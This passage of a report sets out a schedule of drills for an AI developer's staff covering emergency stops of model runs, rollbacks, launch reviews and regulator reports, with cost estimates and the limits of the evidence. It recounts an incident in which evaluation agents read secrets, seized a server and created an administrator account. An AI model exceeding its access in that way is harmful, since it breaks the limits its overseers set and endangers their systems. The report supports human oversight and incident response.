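| Emergency stop | First two steps from memory, then a checklist, with regular drills (analogy) | Every 3 months for each person on call (analogy), and every 6 months for the whole team (judgement) | Staff pause the run within 30 minutes, unless they prove a false alarm, and find every related copy within 2 hours (judgement) |
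| Report to a regulator | Checklist and drill (analogy) | Every 6 months (judgement) | An accurate first report reaches every required contact within 24 hours, and each confirms receipt (judgement) |

Staff making a **launch decision** have weeks to look up the procedure, so they mainly need practice at noticing bad evidence. In the warm-up, they could spend two hours reviewing the file for an invented model. OpenAI's framework requires testers to use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses dangerous requests, since refusals would hide what it can do. An organiser could therefore include a test in which the model appeared harmless because it refused half the questions. As with the pump drills, some files should contain no serious flaw.

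Rolling back a model is a good candidate for a drill because staff should rarely need to do it. Anthropic's 2025 policy said that if the company couldn't protect a model adequately, it would replace it with a less capable one, but that such steps "should rarely be necessary". A new model is most likely to need withdrawing soon after launch, so the week before launch is a sensible time to rehearse. The team should also practise restoring the new model, as Google's failed test showed.

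**The emergency stop.** OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* shows how much can happen while responders work out what an alert means. On 19 July a security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. During that time, agents read 956 passwords and other secrets, took control of one of OpenAI's servers and created an administrator account.

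Under OpenAI's newer rule, staff should pause the activity about an hour after a serious alert. If the rule had applied here, the pause would have come at about 13:03, before any of those three events. But it covers alerts from the software that checks models' reasoning, and this alert came from a different tool. Responders linked the alert to the evaluation only later, and until then they couldn't have known which activity to pause. A drill should therefore begin with an ambiguous alert that staff have to trace themselves.

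The six steps might be to read the alert, pause the run, find related runs and copies, lock the weights, save the logs and tell the incident leader. Searching for copies is easy to forget because nothing about a stopped run prompts it, like the safety steps that soldiers left out. Organisers should hide at least one extra copy in each team exercise.

The three-month interval comes from the CPR trial in which refreshers every two months were barely better than refreshers every three months. That trial is a weak basis for scheduling engineers, so the company should treat three months as a starting point. If more than a few people fail, the company could move to monthly drills. Anyone who fails should try again within two weeks.

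In-Q-Tel's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) lists nine topics for an incident policy, several of which belong on the checklist. One is whether to keep watching an incident or intervene. Watching may reveal more about what a model is doing, but it also gives the model time to do more harm, so staff need a rule for this before an alert arrives.

**The report to a regulator.** Staff can read the instructions as they go, so a drill mostly tests whether they can recognise a reportable incident and reach the right person. OpenAI's 2026 framework says that staff will use information from the investigation and the repairs to write a report. If they wait until both are finished, they could miss a 24-hour deadline. The organiser should call for the report halfway through the investigation, so that staff must write "not yet known" in some boxes. Staff should send the report to test addresses,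 or warn the regulators first.

Suppose the developer has 24 people on call and six major launches a year. Over the year, this is the staff time it would need:

| Practice | People | Length | Times a year | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual emergency-stop drill | 24 | 30 minutes | 4 | 48 |
| Team emergency-stop exercise | 12 | 2 hours | 2 | 48 |
| Rollback drill | 6 | 1 hour | 6 | 36 |
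| Launch-decision warm-up | 10 | 2 hours | 2 | 40 |
| Regulator-report drill | 6 | 3 hours | 2 | 36 |
| **Total** | | | | **208** |

This adds up to about five weeks of one person's work. The estimate excludes computing costs and the time needed to write good scenarios, which could easily double it. Each extra launch warm-up would add 20 hours.

### Where the analogy is weak

Much of the evidence behind this schedule comes from people who already knew which task they had to do. In Anderson and colleagues' trial, for example, the nurses knew they were there to do CPR. Staff at an AI developer may spend most of an emergency working out what is happening. Axios reports that OpenAI concedes some early signals could have led to a faster response to the Hugging Face breach. Staff saw some of those signals at the time but didn't recognise how serious they were. More practice with the stop command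 wouldn't have solved that problem, but practice with varied and misleading alerts might have, though the evidence for such practice comes from small experiments with pilots.

These are also group decisions, so an engineer may pass every individual drill and still wait an hour while two executives disagree about whether to stop a run. The six-month interval for team exercises is more of a guess than the three-month interval for individuals, because there is so little research on skill decay in teams.

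Studies of skill decay usually test people on the same task they learned, but procedures at AI developers change. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, about one every five weeks. After the February rewrite, most of the changes concerned definitions, reports and outside review, so staff may not have had to relearn much. A new tool is a bigger change. OpenAI is developing one that can halt evaluations across the company, and an engineer who has practised the old method for a year may try a command that no longer works. A company should hold a short extra drill whenever its tools or emergency steps change, even if the last drill was two weeks ago.

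Staff turnover has a similar effect. OpenAI's 2023 framework planned to rotate its safety advisory group's members every year and hold drills at least once a year. Someone who joined the day after a drill could have served almost a full term without taking part in one. New staff should pass the emergency-stop drill before they first go on call. A team's pass should also expire if, say, a third of the people who earned it have left.

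Automation could make the skills fade faster. OpenAI's planned automatic stop is a sensible safeguard, since software can act before an engineer is able to respond. But if it handles most alerts, staff will rarely stop a run themselves, and the cases left to them will be the ones the software missed or couldn't stop. Teams should hold at least one exercise a year with the automatic stop switched off. Another should begin after the software has stopped the run, so that staff practise deciding whether it is safe to restart.

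A developer could start replacing the analogies with direct evidence by recording each person's first attempt and the time since their last drill. It could also randomly assign half its on-call staff to practise every three months and the other half every six, then test each person with an unfamiliar alert at the end of their three or six months. With 12 people in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were huge, such as pass rates of 85% and 32%. Several developers would have to use the same test and pool their results to learn whether the extra drills are worth the time.
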